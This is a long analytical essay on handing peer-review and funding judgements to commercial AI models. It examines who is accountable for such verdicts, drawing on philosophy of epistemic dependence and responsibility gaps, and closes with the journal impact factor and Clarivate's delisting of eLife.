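# Delegating scholarly judgement to commercial AI systems: who answers for the verdict

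## What scholarly judgement is, and what it means to answer for it

Scholarly judgement is a reasoned verdict on whether a piece of research is correct, new and important enough to publish, fund or rely on. For decades researchers have judged one another's work mainly through peer review, in which people in the same field assess a paper or grant proposal before a journal, conference or funder decides on it. Some of these bodies have recently given part of the work to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer written requests, and a few have let a model's output determine the decision. Private companies train and run most of these models. When a verdict reached this way is wrong, it can be hard to say who owed the author good reasons for it and who has to correct it.

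### How peer review works

Journals everywhere follow much the same routine. According to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), the editor or editorial office first checks a manuscript for completeness, writing and adherence to the journal's guidelines. A rejection at this stage, without full review, is called a desk rejection. Manuscripts that pass go to two or three reviewers, who write reports. The editor may then ask for a revision and send it out for review again. In most models of review, authors never learn who reviewed their manuscript, and in some, the reviewers don't know who wrote it.

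The editor decides what a journal publishes, with advice from reviewers. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, part of the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), makes the editor "ultimately responsible" for everything the journal selects. The editor can reject a paper at any time before publication, even after accepting it, and for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a poor fit with the journal.

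The main venues in computer science are conferences, which review full papers and spread the decision over more people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchy at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its 17,886 reviewers recommended decisions to 1,728 area chairs, who ran the discussion of each paper and made their own recommendations. The 251 senior area chairs above them handled borderline papers and helped the four programme chairs make the final decisions. The conference accepted 26.6 percent of submissions.

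Reviewers must judge some qualities of a paper before anyone can know the right answer. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and asked whether reliable evidence for the right answer exists when the decision is due. They rated only completeness of reporting as fairly reliable, because omissions are visible in the manuscript. They rated five criteria as partly checkable: technical correctness, adequacy of method, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics. A reviewer may miss an error in a proof, for example, and authors may promise code that never appears. Wang and colleagues hold that no reliable standard is available at the time for the other four: novelty, significance, fit with the venue and clarity.

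Novelty is more open to checking than they suggest, since a good literature search can establish that a result is old. They are surely right about significance, because the evidence for it lies in what other researchers do with the paper over the following years. They also point out that no fixed rule leads from the criteria to a recommendation, or from several recommendations to a decision. Two reviewers who agree that a paper is sound but modest may still make opposite recommendations.

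This matters for delegation because, if nobody can tell whether a verdict on importance is right when it is made, the author has to rely on the reasons given for it and on someone who will answer for them.

### More papers than reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. Submissions to CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same period. Journals outside computer science are under pressure too. Rosenfield, who edits an optometry journal, reports in *Is the Present Peer-review System Sustainable?* (2026) that its submissions have risen by about 85 percent since 2021, and calls finding willing reviewers the hardest part of the job. Rosenfield estimates that a good review takes 10 to 20 hours of unpaid work.

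If every ICML submission received three reviews and each review took ten hours, reviewing would take about 740,000 hours in total, or 41 hours per reviewer. The ten-hour estimate comes from another field, and ICML's reviewers may well work faster, but if they do, they take less care.

Conferences have tried to meet the demand for reviews by recruiting more reviewers. ICML requires qualified authors who submit papers to review as well. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Much of the reviewing falls on graduate students, postdocs and junior professors. But a larger pool does not bring more of the specialist expertise needed to review a hard paper. An LLM that can produce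 thousands of reviews in a day obviously appeals to a programme chair with a deadline.

### Responsibility and accountability

Epistemic responsibility is the duty to have good grounds for what one asserts or decides, and to be able to give them. A reviewer who rejects a proof because its third lemma fails must have found the failure and be able to show where it is. A conscientious reviewer does this even though neglecting it could go unnoticed for years.

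The political scientist Mark Bovens developed a widely used definition of accountability in 2007 while examining whether European Union institutions were accountable enough. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a superior, a court or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

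The consequences need only be possible, but Bovens insists on that possibility because without it the actor is merely supplying information. They can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a damaged reputation. They can also come from a different body than the one that exposed the failure, as when parliament acts on an ombudsman's findings. For a similar reason, openness alone does not make an actor accountable. A conference could publish every instruction it gave to an AI reviewer and still be unaccountable for the results if no author or committee could question a particular review and no consequences could follow.

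Bovens also describes "the problem of many hands". So many people handle a decision in a large organisation that an outsider cannot work out who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of the rest, or each individual for their own part. Peer review combines several of these. ICMJE's rule makes the editor, as the person at the top, answer for everything. ICML also makes reviewers individually answerable for the entire content of their reviews, whatever AI tools they used.

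### Who answers in ordinary review

In principle, a human reviewer answers to the editor, who can query a report, discount it or stop inviting the reviewer. The editor answers to authors who appeal, to the publisher and to the journal's readers.

In practice, reviewers answer for their judgements less fully than that. Authors can question an anonymous reviewer only through the editor, and colleagues in the field never learn who wrote a lazy or spiteful report. Wang and colleagues list ways in which incentives bias reviews: a rival marks a paper down, a junior reviewer avoids taking a clear position for fear of retaliation, and a busy reviewer skims. Reviewers often disagree honestly, and because so many criteria have no checkable answer, an editor can rarely tell such a report from honest disagreement. ICML threatens penalties for low-quality reviews and disciplinary action for invented content.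 Elsewhere, the usual penalty for a poor review is that the editor does not ask again, which may not deter a tired reviewer.

Human reviewers do not reliably find errors either. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could identify certain flaws. *An overview of the peer review process in biomedical sciences* (2024) describes peer review as slow, subjective and prone to bias and fraud, but it also cites a study in the *Lancet* in which 400 readers, who did not know which version they had, rated manuscripts higher after review and editing.

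So AI does not have a very high standard to meet. Ordinary review does have one advantage: the editor knows who the reviewer is and, if a report looks wrong, can ask them what the objection was. This works less well when the reviewer has relied on an LLM. The European University Institute Library's guide *Accountability in peer review and responsibility* describes a gap between formal responsibility, which the reviewer keeps by signing the report, and substantive responsibility, part of which has moved to the technology. The guide holds that the people and institutions who allow LLMs to be used this way must answer for it. Whether a machine could ever bear some of that responsibility itself is a separate philosophical dispute.

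### How a commercial model reaches a verdict

The provider, the company that trains and runs the model, shapes an AI review before anyone reads it. It trains the model on a very large body of text, then adjusts it using the preferences of human raters, who compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. Verma argues that the values of the company and its raters enter the model at this stage. The OpenAI models Verma examined leaned towards benevolence and tolerance of others' views, which are welcome in an assistant but questionable in a referee.

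The operator is the journal, conference, funder or other body that applies the model to scholarly work. It picks a model and version, and writes instructions that specify which criteria to apply, what scale to score on and how severe to be. It may also set parameters such as "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the wording, or the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. The operator then submits the paper, and the model usually returns a written critique with scores. A person, or a few lines of code, has to turn that into a decision.

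Each of these choices can change the result. Verma and colleagues gave six OpenAI models the same 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, with instructions taken from the conference's reviewer guidelines. They collected three reviews of each manuscript at each of several settings. Four of the models accepted almost every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds.

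Verma compares these figures with the conference's real acceptance rate of under 25 percent. That comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of that year's submissions. The instructions also gave no target acceptance rate, whereas a conference has a limited number of places. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. These limitations do less to explain the difference between the models. GPT-4o would almost certainly have accepted a paper that GPT-5 had about a one in three chance of rejecting, so an author's result could change because of a choice of model that the author had no part in and might never hear about.

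### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity here means that the people affected by a verdict cannot see how it was reached. It has three sources, which need different remedies.

One is the model's own workings. While an LLM processes a paper, its internal state is long lists of numbers, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls "opaque to a human reader". A team at the AI company Anthropic spent years trying to explain such networks completely. In December 2026, team member Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025)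 explained a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Tools that translate the internal numbers into plain text have gone better, though Anthropic's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable way around this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. The reasons in an AI review are therefore also output, and nobody can yet confirm in general that they produced the score, although human reviewers rationalise too.

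Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from being able to tell an author why the model rated their paper unoriginal.

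Company secrecy is a separate obstacle that no scientific advance removes. Providers commonly keep their training data and model designs to themselves. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admired Goodfire's results but regretted that outsiders have no idea whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are not public. The operator can also withhold the instructions it gives the model. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, an outsider who also has the instructions and settings can run the same version on the same paper, although the model's internal numbers remain just as hard to interpret.

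Sometimes nobody can identify the operator. Among ICML reviewers who worked under a total ban on LLMs and answered an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent said they had used one. An author who received one of those reviews could not know that a model was involved, which model it was, or what the reviewer had asked it. Under ICML's rules the reviewer still answers for every word, but the organisers can enforce the ban only where they detect the use. Publishing the model's parameters or explaining its neurons would do little to help such an author, who cannot name the actor with which Bovens's definition begins.

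### Five questions for any case

Cases of delegation differ in almost every detail, from the kind of research judged to the weight given to the model's output, but asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. Who chose the system? The choice of model alone can move an acceptance rate by a third, so whoever made it has already influenced the verdicts.
2. Who ran it? This means the operator who wrote the instructions and submitted the work, which may be an institution or a single reviewer acting in secret.
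3. What could outsiders inspect? They might have had the instructions, the model version and the full output, or only a score, or nothing.
4. Who answered for the result? Somebody may have had to explain the verdict to a forum that could impose consequences, or each party may have pointed to another.
5. What remedy existed? An author or applicant with a good objection needs someone with the power to reconsider the verdict, and needs that person to act before the place in the programme or the grant money has gone to someone else.

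## Whether responsibility for a judgement can pass to a machine

Some critics of AI review hold that when a machine has reached a verdict on a paper, nobody can answer for it, however carefully the journal or funder arranges things. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A scholarly verdict needs someone who can give the reasons for it and defend them.
2. An AI system cannot be that someone.
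3. A human who merely passes on the system's verdict does not have the reasons either.
4. So nobody answers for the verdict.

### Who makes the argument

The management scholar Bhardwaj (2026) writes in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, an essay for Times Higher Education, that LLMs have no stake in whether a finding is true and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong", whereas human reviewers, for all their biases, "can be questioned and persuaded". Once an editor relies on an AI-generated score, or a reviewer pastes in a machine's draft with a few edits, it becomes hard to say where human responsibility ends. The editor, the publisher and the vendor might each be held responsible for the decision, and each can blame the others.

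The biologist Carl Bergstrom, who wrote an essay on AI and peer review with Joe Bak-Coleman for *Nature* in 2025, gives a reason for the third premise. Another researcher, Dritjon Gruda, had recommended using LLMs to rephrase a reviewer's notes, so long as they did not write the whole review. According to the news site Mind Matters (2025), Bergstrom replied that having an LLM synthesise superficial notes "falls far, far short of writing an adequate peer review". Bergstrom holds that writing is thinking. If he is right, reviewers who skip the writing also skip the stage where they would have worked out their reasons.

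Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, gives the most careful argument on this question, though it concerns authors. Its central term is "authorial warrant", a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the particular claims they make. A researcher who lets a model tidy the grammar keeps that capacity. It is at risk in what Mirończuk calls cognitive delegation, where the researcher uses the model's output as a basis for deciding which sources, methods or interpretations should count. A model cannot hold warrant, so nobody holds it if no human does.

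Reviewers make claims too. A reviewer who lets a model decide that the sample is too small has delegated part of the verdict, unlike one who only has it correct the report's spelling. Mirończuk accepts cognitive delegation when the human evaluates the output in a way that suits the task, even if the human could not produce the same result from scratch. The argument's conclusion therefore applies only to people who pass on a verdict without evaluating it.

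### Verdicts and advice

The first premise is too broad if it covers everything a reviewer writes. An author who learns from a model that equation 4 has a sign error can check it, and it doesn't matter who noticed the error. The author can also ignore bad advice, but not a rejection. Turner (2026) makes this distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, arguing that AI reviews may do the job of improving papers, but an accountable editor must still decide what to publish.

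In journals, though, much of what looks like advice is compulsory. The bioinformatician Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that authors in a standard review cycle must reply to every comment, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper, and is much less worried about AI reviews that authors may ignore. So the first premise should cover any comment an author has to act on, as well as the final decision.

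Signatories of the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that peer review assumes authors chose their claims and are prepared to defend them. An author who meets that standard seems to have little reason to accept a rejection that nobody is prepared to defend.

In *Responsibility Is Not Required for Authorship* (2025), which Mirończuk discusses, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that in very large collaborations there is often no one who can answer for the whole paper. Scientists accept those papers anyway, so he concludes that an inability to answer for a whole paper cannot be what disqualifies AI from authorship. Mirończuk replies that each contributor only has to be able to defend their own claims.

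That reply works better for reviews than for the papers Levy has in mind. A referee report usually runs to a page or two, and one person can answer for all of it. A conference decision draws on several reports and a discussion, but each participant can still explain their own part. Ordinary review often falls short of this standard, as when a rejection is only two lines long, but that is a reason to criticise such reviews rather than to drop the standard.

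### What a model lacks

Mirończuk supports the second premise on the grounds that a model cannot understand, justify or defend a claim, and that it is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

The claim that a machine cannot justify a judgement looks increasingly weak. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026) cites recent mathematics, including an AI system's formal proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, as evidence that researchers can now delegate research-level reasoning. Whether or not such a system understands anything, it has produced a justification that other people can check, which is what an author wants from a referee. Bhardwaj asks what it would mean to persuade a bot. In practice, an editor can give the model the author's rebuttal and see whether its assessment changes. But it is hard to know why the assessment changed, because a confident tone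 may sway a model as readily as a good argument, and the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the score.

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor who can face consequences. A conference can stop using a model that reviews badly, but then either the provider loses revenue or nobody faces any consequences. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, uses the common philosophical distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. A referee who rejects a paper without reading it has betrayed the editor, but a model that misreads the paper has malfunctioned, and resenting it makes no sense.

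A sceptic could answer that shame and reputation matter only because they make people careful. If a model produces careful judgements without them, an author who relies on it loses little. The strength of this objection depends on how well a good track record can substitute for a responsible person.

### Relying on colleagues

The third premise, that someone who merely passes on a verdict lacks the reasons for it, is plainly true, but it is also true of much respectable scholarship. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a case in which A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reason to believe that A has investigated the matter properly. B may then rationally believe the claim, even if B could not understand A's evidence. Hardwig also argues that a layperson who insists on making up their own mind about such matters will usually end up with worse beliefs.

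Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a certain kind of collision produces "charmed" particles. The experimenters spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment, and roughly 50 more collecting data. They then split into five groups to search more than two million photographs, and found 47 events, 37 of them usable. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained, and none had the skills to make any theoretical revisions the results required.

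An editor with a report from a topologist is often in B's position. The editor may be unable to follow the objection to the proof, and rejects the paper on the topologist's word. Nobody thinks this is scandalous. If the third premise showed that AI review was wrong, it would also show that the editor was wrong, so the difference between the two cases must lie in who or what supplied the judgement.

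Hardwig says that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In a later paper from 1991, which Koskinen quotes, he calls the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Koskinen explains that scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they rely on them to be honest, follow accepted procedures, and document their work so that other experts can re-examine it if something looks wrong. Peer review helps enforce these standards, but it also depends on the honesty and thoroughness of reviewers who may remain anonymous.

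As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, scientists may rely on an instrument as long as somebody understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. An astronomer who cannot build a spectrograph can find someone who can. According to Koskinen, many AI systems have no such person, because their computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the engineers who built them. Scientists who use these systems therefore rely on machines that nobody can vouch for in the usual way.

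Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that a system's opacity prevents people from taking responsibility for it. All empirical research carries some risk of error, and demanding full transparency holds AI to a higher standard than human colleagues. Koskinen herself notes that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to them. Peters seems to be right. No editor can inspect a referee's thinking, and some ways of checking a referee work better on a model, which an editor can test on a thousand papers.

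The kind of claim also affects how much it matters that the chain ends with a machine. If the output identifies a particular step in a proof and explains why it fails, any competent reader can find the evidence in the paper, and the editor can ask a topologist whether the objection is right. When a colleague calls a paper "of limited significance", the editor can rely on the colleague's experience of the field and ask which earlier results make this one look minor. A model will also name earlier results, but the editor has no comparable reason to trust its judgement of importance.

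Hardwig argues that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, but that such interests matter less among peers, because peers can test the argument. An editor who uses a model to judge work outside their own field has given up that protection. If the paper under review exposes a flaw in the model provider's products, the editor has a good reason to ask someone else.

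### Relying on a track record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a way to justify belief in the results of a process that nobody can follow. They write about computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to survey, but they think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but the owner of a reliable machine will probably get another good cup tomorrow, and does not need to know how the machine works.

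Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman does. Researchers must be able to say why they think a simulation is reliable, and why the methods they used to establish this are themselves sound. Four sources can supply the reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result;
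- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

An AI reviewer does poorly on most of these at present. Verification hardly applies, since there is no equation for a good paper that a program could solve. Validation is possible where a criterion has a right answer. For example, researchers can plant errors in papers and count how many the model finds. To check its judgements of importance, they would have to wait years, and by then the provider will probably have replaced the model. This turnover also limits the value of any history of use, because one version's record does not automatically carry over to the next.

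On robustness, the OpenAI models in Verma's experiment accepted widely differing numbers of the same set of papers. Even if they had agreed, they might have made the same mistakes. Li cites the criticism that AI systems "think alike", which Baumann and colleagues made of studies that use one model to judge another's reviews.

Human review also fares poorly here, because it relies almost entirely on expert knowledge, the weakest of the four sources, and few journals have ever tested their referees. Reliabilists can fairly say that AI review is at least testable. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat strong human ones on every measure they could construct, although Li objects that ChatGPT did some of the judging and that the former editors who also judged had not read the papers closely enough.

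Philosophers disagree about what follows if a system is reliable. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen in *Synthese*, cites AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that scientists can be justified in relying on an opaque model without the kind of trust she describes. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), however, argue in *The epistemic cost of opacity* that a medical system's opacity can undermine a doctor's knowledge even when the system is reliable.

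AlphaFold2 is a poor example for peer review. Biologists can check its predictions by determining a protein's structure in the laboratory, but no laboratory test can show whether a paper deserved a place at a conference.

Even a perfect test of a model's reliability would not explain its verdict on a particular paper. If a model that is right about nine papers in ten decided alone on 20,000 submissions, the organisers would have good grounds for believing any one verdict, but about 2,000 would be wrong. When the authors who received those verdicts asked why, the organisers could tell them only that the model is usually right. That is a reason to use the model, but it gives an author nothing about the paper to dispute. A reliable model that also gave reasons people could check would avoid this problem, provided somebody had the job of checking them.

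### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn undermine the usual ways of assigning blame. If an ordinary machine causes harm, the operator is responsible if they ignored the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine failed despite correct use. Both verdicts assume that the person blamed could predict and control the machine's behaviour. A machine that forms its own rules from experience can behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could foresee, and it then seems unfair to blame them. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept some harms for which it can justly hold nobody responsible.

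An LLM reviewer fits this description only in part. Its parameters normally stay fixed until the provider releases a new version, so an operator can test it in advance. But no one, not even the company that trained it, can predict what it will write about a particular paper.

Critics of Matthias reply that unpredictability does not excuse people who chose to use an unpredictable machine. The ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that technology alone never creates a responsibility gap, because people decide how to allocate responsibility as they develop and adopt it. Her argument is convincing for peer review. A programme chair who lets a model reject papers has chosen the model, written its instructions and decided how much weight to give its output, and can answer for each of those decisions. Under ICMJE's recommendations, a medical journal's editor is responsible for everything the journal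 selects, so formally there is no responsibility gap.

The conclusion that "nobody answers" is therefore false if it means that nobody can face questions and consequences, since an editor can apologise, reverse the decision or resign. It may still be true in the sense the first premise requires, because an editor who resigns over a bad verdict may be no more able than anyone else to explain it. Epistemic responsibility and accountability normally go together, but careless delegation separates them.

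The editor can put this right by asking a competent person to judge the paper afresh. The new verdict then comes with reasons that someone holds. This is easy for a few appeals, but doing it for 2,000 would bring back much of the work that the model was supposed to save, and an operator who plans to delegate ought to budget for it.

### Overseers in name only

Institutions often respond to the worry about responsibility by placing a human between the machine and the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear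 plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where operators had to make sense of a failing automated system under pressure.

Peer review could easily end up with the same arrangement. ICML 2026 had 251 senior area chairs for 24,661 submissions. If a conference that size let a model write every review and asked only the senior area chairs to approve the results, each would have about 98 papers. Spending an hour on each would take nearly two and a half full working weeks, and an hour is not long enough to check a hard proof. Most would approve the model's recommendation and hope it was right. If a good paper were then rejected because of an invented objection, the organisers could name a person who had approved the rejection.

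Koskinen considers a more philosophical version of this arrangement, in which a human and an AI system form one "extended" agent and the human takes responsibility for the whole. She doubts that this can be reconciled with the accepted account of trust in science, because the person who is supposed to vouch for the agent cannot see how part of it works. Elish's cases also suggest a practical reason for doubt, since accepting responsibility for a system does not give anyone the ability to control it.

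A real overseer needs enough time and expertise to find a mistake, access to the reasons behind the output, and the authority to overrule it. An institution that provides none of these shifts the blame for an error to a person who could not have prevented it.

### A condition for delegated claims

Stoyanov and Ilieva, two researchers in Sofia, have turned some of these ideas into a formal condition. They ask when a researcher may present something that an LLM produced as scientifically warranted, meaning that there is adequate reason to accept it. For a claim *g*, they require:

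**P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅**

P(g) is 1 when somebody presents the claim as warranted. V(g) is 1 when humans have completed the checks that a claim of this kind needs. R(g) is the set of identifiable people who take responsibility for presenting the claim, and this set must not be empty. O(g) ranges from 0, when humans did all the work, to 1, when LLMs did. The requirement is the same whether LLMs did all of the work, some of it or none of it.

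Depending on the claim, checking it may mean repeating a calculation, reading a cited source or going through an argument step by step. Completing these checks does not make the claim true, and the checker may well find that it lacks support, in which case nobody may present it as warranted in that form. The responsible person has to understand the main chain of evidence and inference and be ready to explain or reconsider it, but need not be able to reproduce every technical operation. This allows the kind of dependence that Hardwig described.

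Stoyanov and Ilieva also anticipate the problem of overseers who put their names to a claim without controlling the work behind it. Besides the formal condition, they require what the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control. The responsible person must be able to intervene in the work and respond to reasons for correcting, repeating or rejecting it.

The condition has weak points. The definition of R(g) excludes machines, so the argument's second premise is a stipulation. V(g) is either 0 or 1, although checking comes in degrees. The formula leaves out guidance control, the requirement that does most to rule out a token signature, and there is no measure of how much control is enough. A conference could therefore meet the condition as written by having somebody tick a box marked "verified".

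Stoyanov and Ilieva wrote their verification requirement for authors and treat peer review as a separate, independent check. The requirement applies fairly easily to reviewers too, because a report also makes claims that somebody presents as justified. "The control group is too small" is one such claim. The recommendation to reject is another, since a reviewer could be right about every fault but wrong that together they justify rejection. It is unclear how anyone could completely verify a claim about importance, but at a minimum, a person who knows the field should have read the paper and formed a view.

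### Three ways to use an AI report

In Ctrl. Alt. Tim's newsletter *Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity* (2025), a researcher describes receiving a review that the reviewer had pasted from an AI into the form without reading or changing it. The newsletter criticises such reviewers for wanting the recognition for a review without doing the labour.

Under Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition, V(g) is 0 for every claim in the report, so the reviewer may not present any of them as warranted, even the correct ones. The reviewer's name is on the report and the editor can impose a penalty, so the reviewer is accountable in a sense. But if the editor asks what is wrong with the third lemma, the reviewer will have to find out or ask the model again. Meanwhile, the author may have spent a week replying to objections that no person has held. The original argument describes this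 case, and it succeeds here as far as reasons are concerned.

Suppose another reviewer gets the same report from the same model but checks every point. They reread the lemma, look up the citations, delete four wrong objections and keep five that hold. O(g) may still be close to 1, since the model found all five, but V(g) is 1 and the reviewer can defend each objection to the editor. Mirończuk's test gives the same result, because the reviewer can reconstruct the reasoning without appealing to the model's authority.

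Many researchers seem willing to let AI assist a peer reviewer but not replace one. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, cited by Mirończuk, more than 60 percent rejected having AI write the initial review report, while 57 percent accepted using it to help a human reviewer, for instance by answering questions about the manuscript.

Checking every point in the model's report still leaves a gap, because a reviewer who works through the list may miss a fatal flaw that the model missed. The recommendation also needs a judgement of the whole paper, which nine separate checks do not supply. Bergstrom's point about writing applies here, and reading the paper first would help. Mirończuk cites an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026) in which people who worked out their own ideas before turning to ChatGPT did best on a later task without it. The task was creative problem-solving, so the result is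 only suggestive for reviewing, but a referee who has already formed an opinion could at least notice what the model left out.

Finally, a funding panel receives a list of proposals with only an AI score beside each. A score of 4 out of 10 contains no lemma to reread and no citation to look up. If the panel members read the proposals themselves, they can form their own reasons and treat the score as one more opinion. If they fund from the top of the list until the money runs out, V(g) is 0 for every verdict, however conscientious they are. Adding all their names to R(g) would not help, since none of them controls the scoring.

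A reliabilist could defend the panel if tests on similar proposals had shown that the scores predicted outcomes well. That would justify believing that low-scoring proposals are usually weaker. It would not give a rejected applicant any reasons to contest, and the panel members could not supply any if asked. The careless reviewer could have read the report before pasting it in, but the panel received only a score. The people who decided to give it only a score should therefore answer for its verdicts.

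## Commercial citation indicators as an earlier delegation

Long before LLMs existed, hiring and promotion committees were judging researchers partly by the journal impact factor, a number produced by a company. It measures how often, on average, other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Although it describes the journal as a whole, committees have used it to judge single papers and the people who wrote them.

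### How the impact factor works

The analytics company Clarivate owns the impact factor and publishes it every year. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the definition:

**Impact factor = citations this year to items from the previous two years ÷ articles and reviews published in those two years**

In an example from Clarivate's *Quick Reference Guide Journal Citation Reports* (2022), a journal published 928 articles and reviews in 2017 and 2018. Other papers cited what it published in those years 4,786 times in 2019, so its 2019 impact factor was 5.157.

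The impact factor is an average, so one heavily cited article can raise it far above the number of citations most articles receive. Suppose a small journal published ten articles in two years, and the next year one received 91 citations and the other nine received one each. The journal's impact factor would be 100 ÷ 10 = 10.

If the journal also ran an editorial that attracted ten citations, the figure would rise to 11. Citations to editorials count in the numerator, but Clarivate's fact sheet *Journal Citation Reports Journal Impact Factor* confirms that editorials themselves do not count in the denominator. If the journal had no such editorial but retracted its famous article, the impact factor would until recently have stayed at 10. According to Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide 2025* (2025), the company now ignores citations to retracted papers but still counts the papers in the denominator,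 so the figure would be 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. That is probably a better rule, but Clarivate chose it, and every journal's figure now depends on it.

Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but repeating it for a real journal requires Clarivate's citation records, which the company sells by subscription. The biologist Ross Mounce, a long-standing critic, calls impact factors "irreproducible, and easily gameable" in *Web of Science can't handle innovation* (2024).

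### From choosing journals to judging people

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor to help them choose journals for the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. Librarians still use it to manage their collections. It suits that purpose reasonably well, because a librarian buys the whole journal.

If 100 applicants each list 20 papers, a hiring committee would have to read 2,000 papers, many of them outside its members' fields. The CVs already name the journals, and the impact factor gives each journal a number that anyone can compare. In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (2019), McKiernan and colleagues examined review, promotion and tenure documents from American and Canadian universities. They found that 40 percent of research-intensive institutions mentioned the impact factor or a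 closely related term. Of all the institutions that mentioned it, 87 percent supported its use in at least one document, and 63 percent associated it with quality.

A committee that judges candidates by journal impact factor delegates its judgement twice. It relies on the journal's reviewers, who have at least read the paper, and then on Clarivate's citation average for the journal to decide how much weight to give their approval. Nobody at Clarivate has assessed the candidate, and perhaps nobody on the committee has read the candidate's work. The committee chose to use the number, but it can't explain much to a rejected candidate if all it knows about a paper is where it appeared.

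### eLife loses its impact factor

Clarivate's decisions about which journals receive an impact factor matter a great deal to authors because many committees use it. In 2023 eLife, a non-profit journal of biology and medicine, stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. Its editors still choose which papers to send to reviewers. The journal then publishes the reviews beside the paper, with a short assessment that uses a fixed vocabulary for the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence (eLife, 2024). Authors can revise the paper or publish a final version, even if their evidence is rated "incomplete" or "inadequate".

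On 23 October 2024, Clarivate stopped adding eLife's papers to the Web of Science index from which the journal got its impact factor. On 12 November, eLife learned that the removal would be permanent. Clarivate offered to list the journal partially in another index if eLife supplied a feed that left out papers with the two lowest ratings for evidence. HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife’s Indexing Status* puts these papers at about 7 percent of eLife's final versions. But Clarivate gives no impact factor to partially indexed journals, so eLife would lose its own, most recently 6.4.

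Clarivate argued mainly that untrustworthy papers could otherwise benefit from being indexed. Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, told Research Information, in *100 institutions declare support for eLife model*, that the company supports new forms of peer review but has to apply any policy to every journal without exception.

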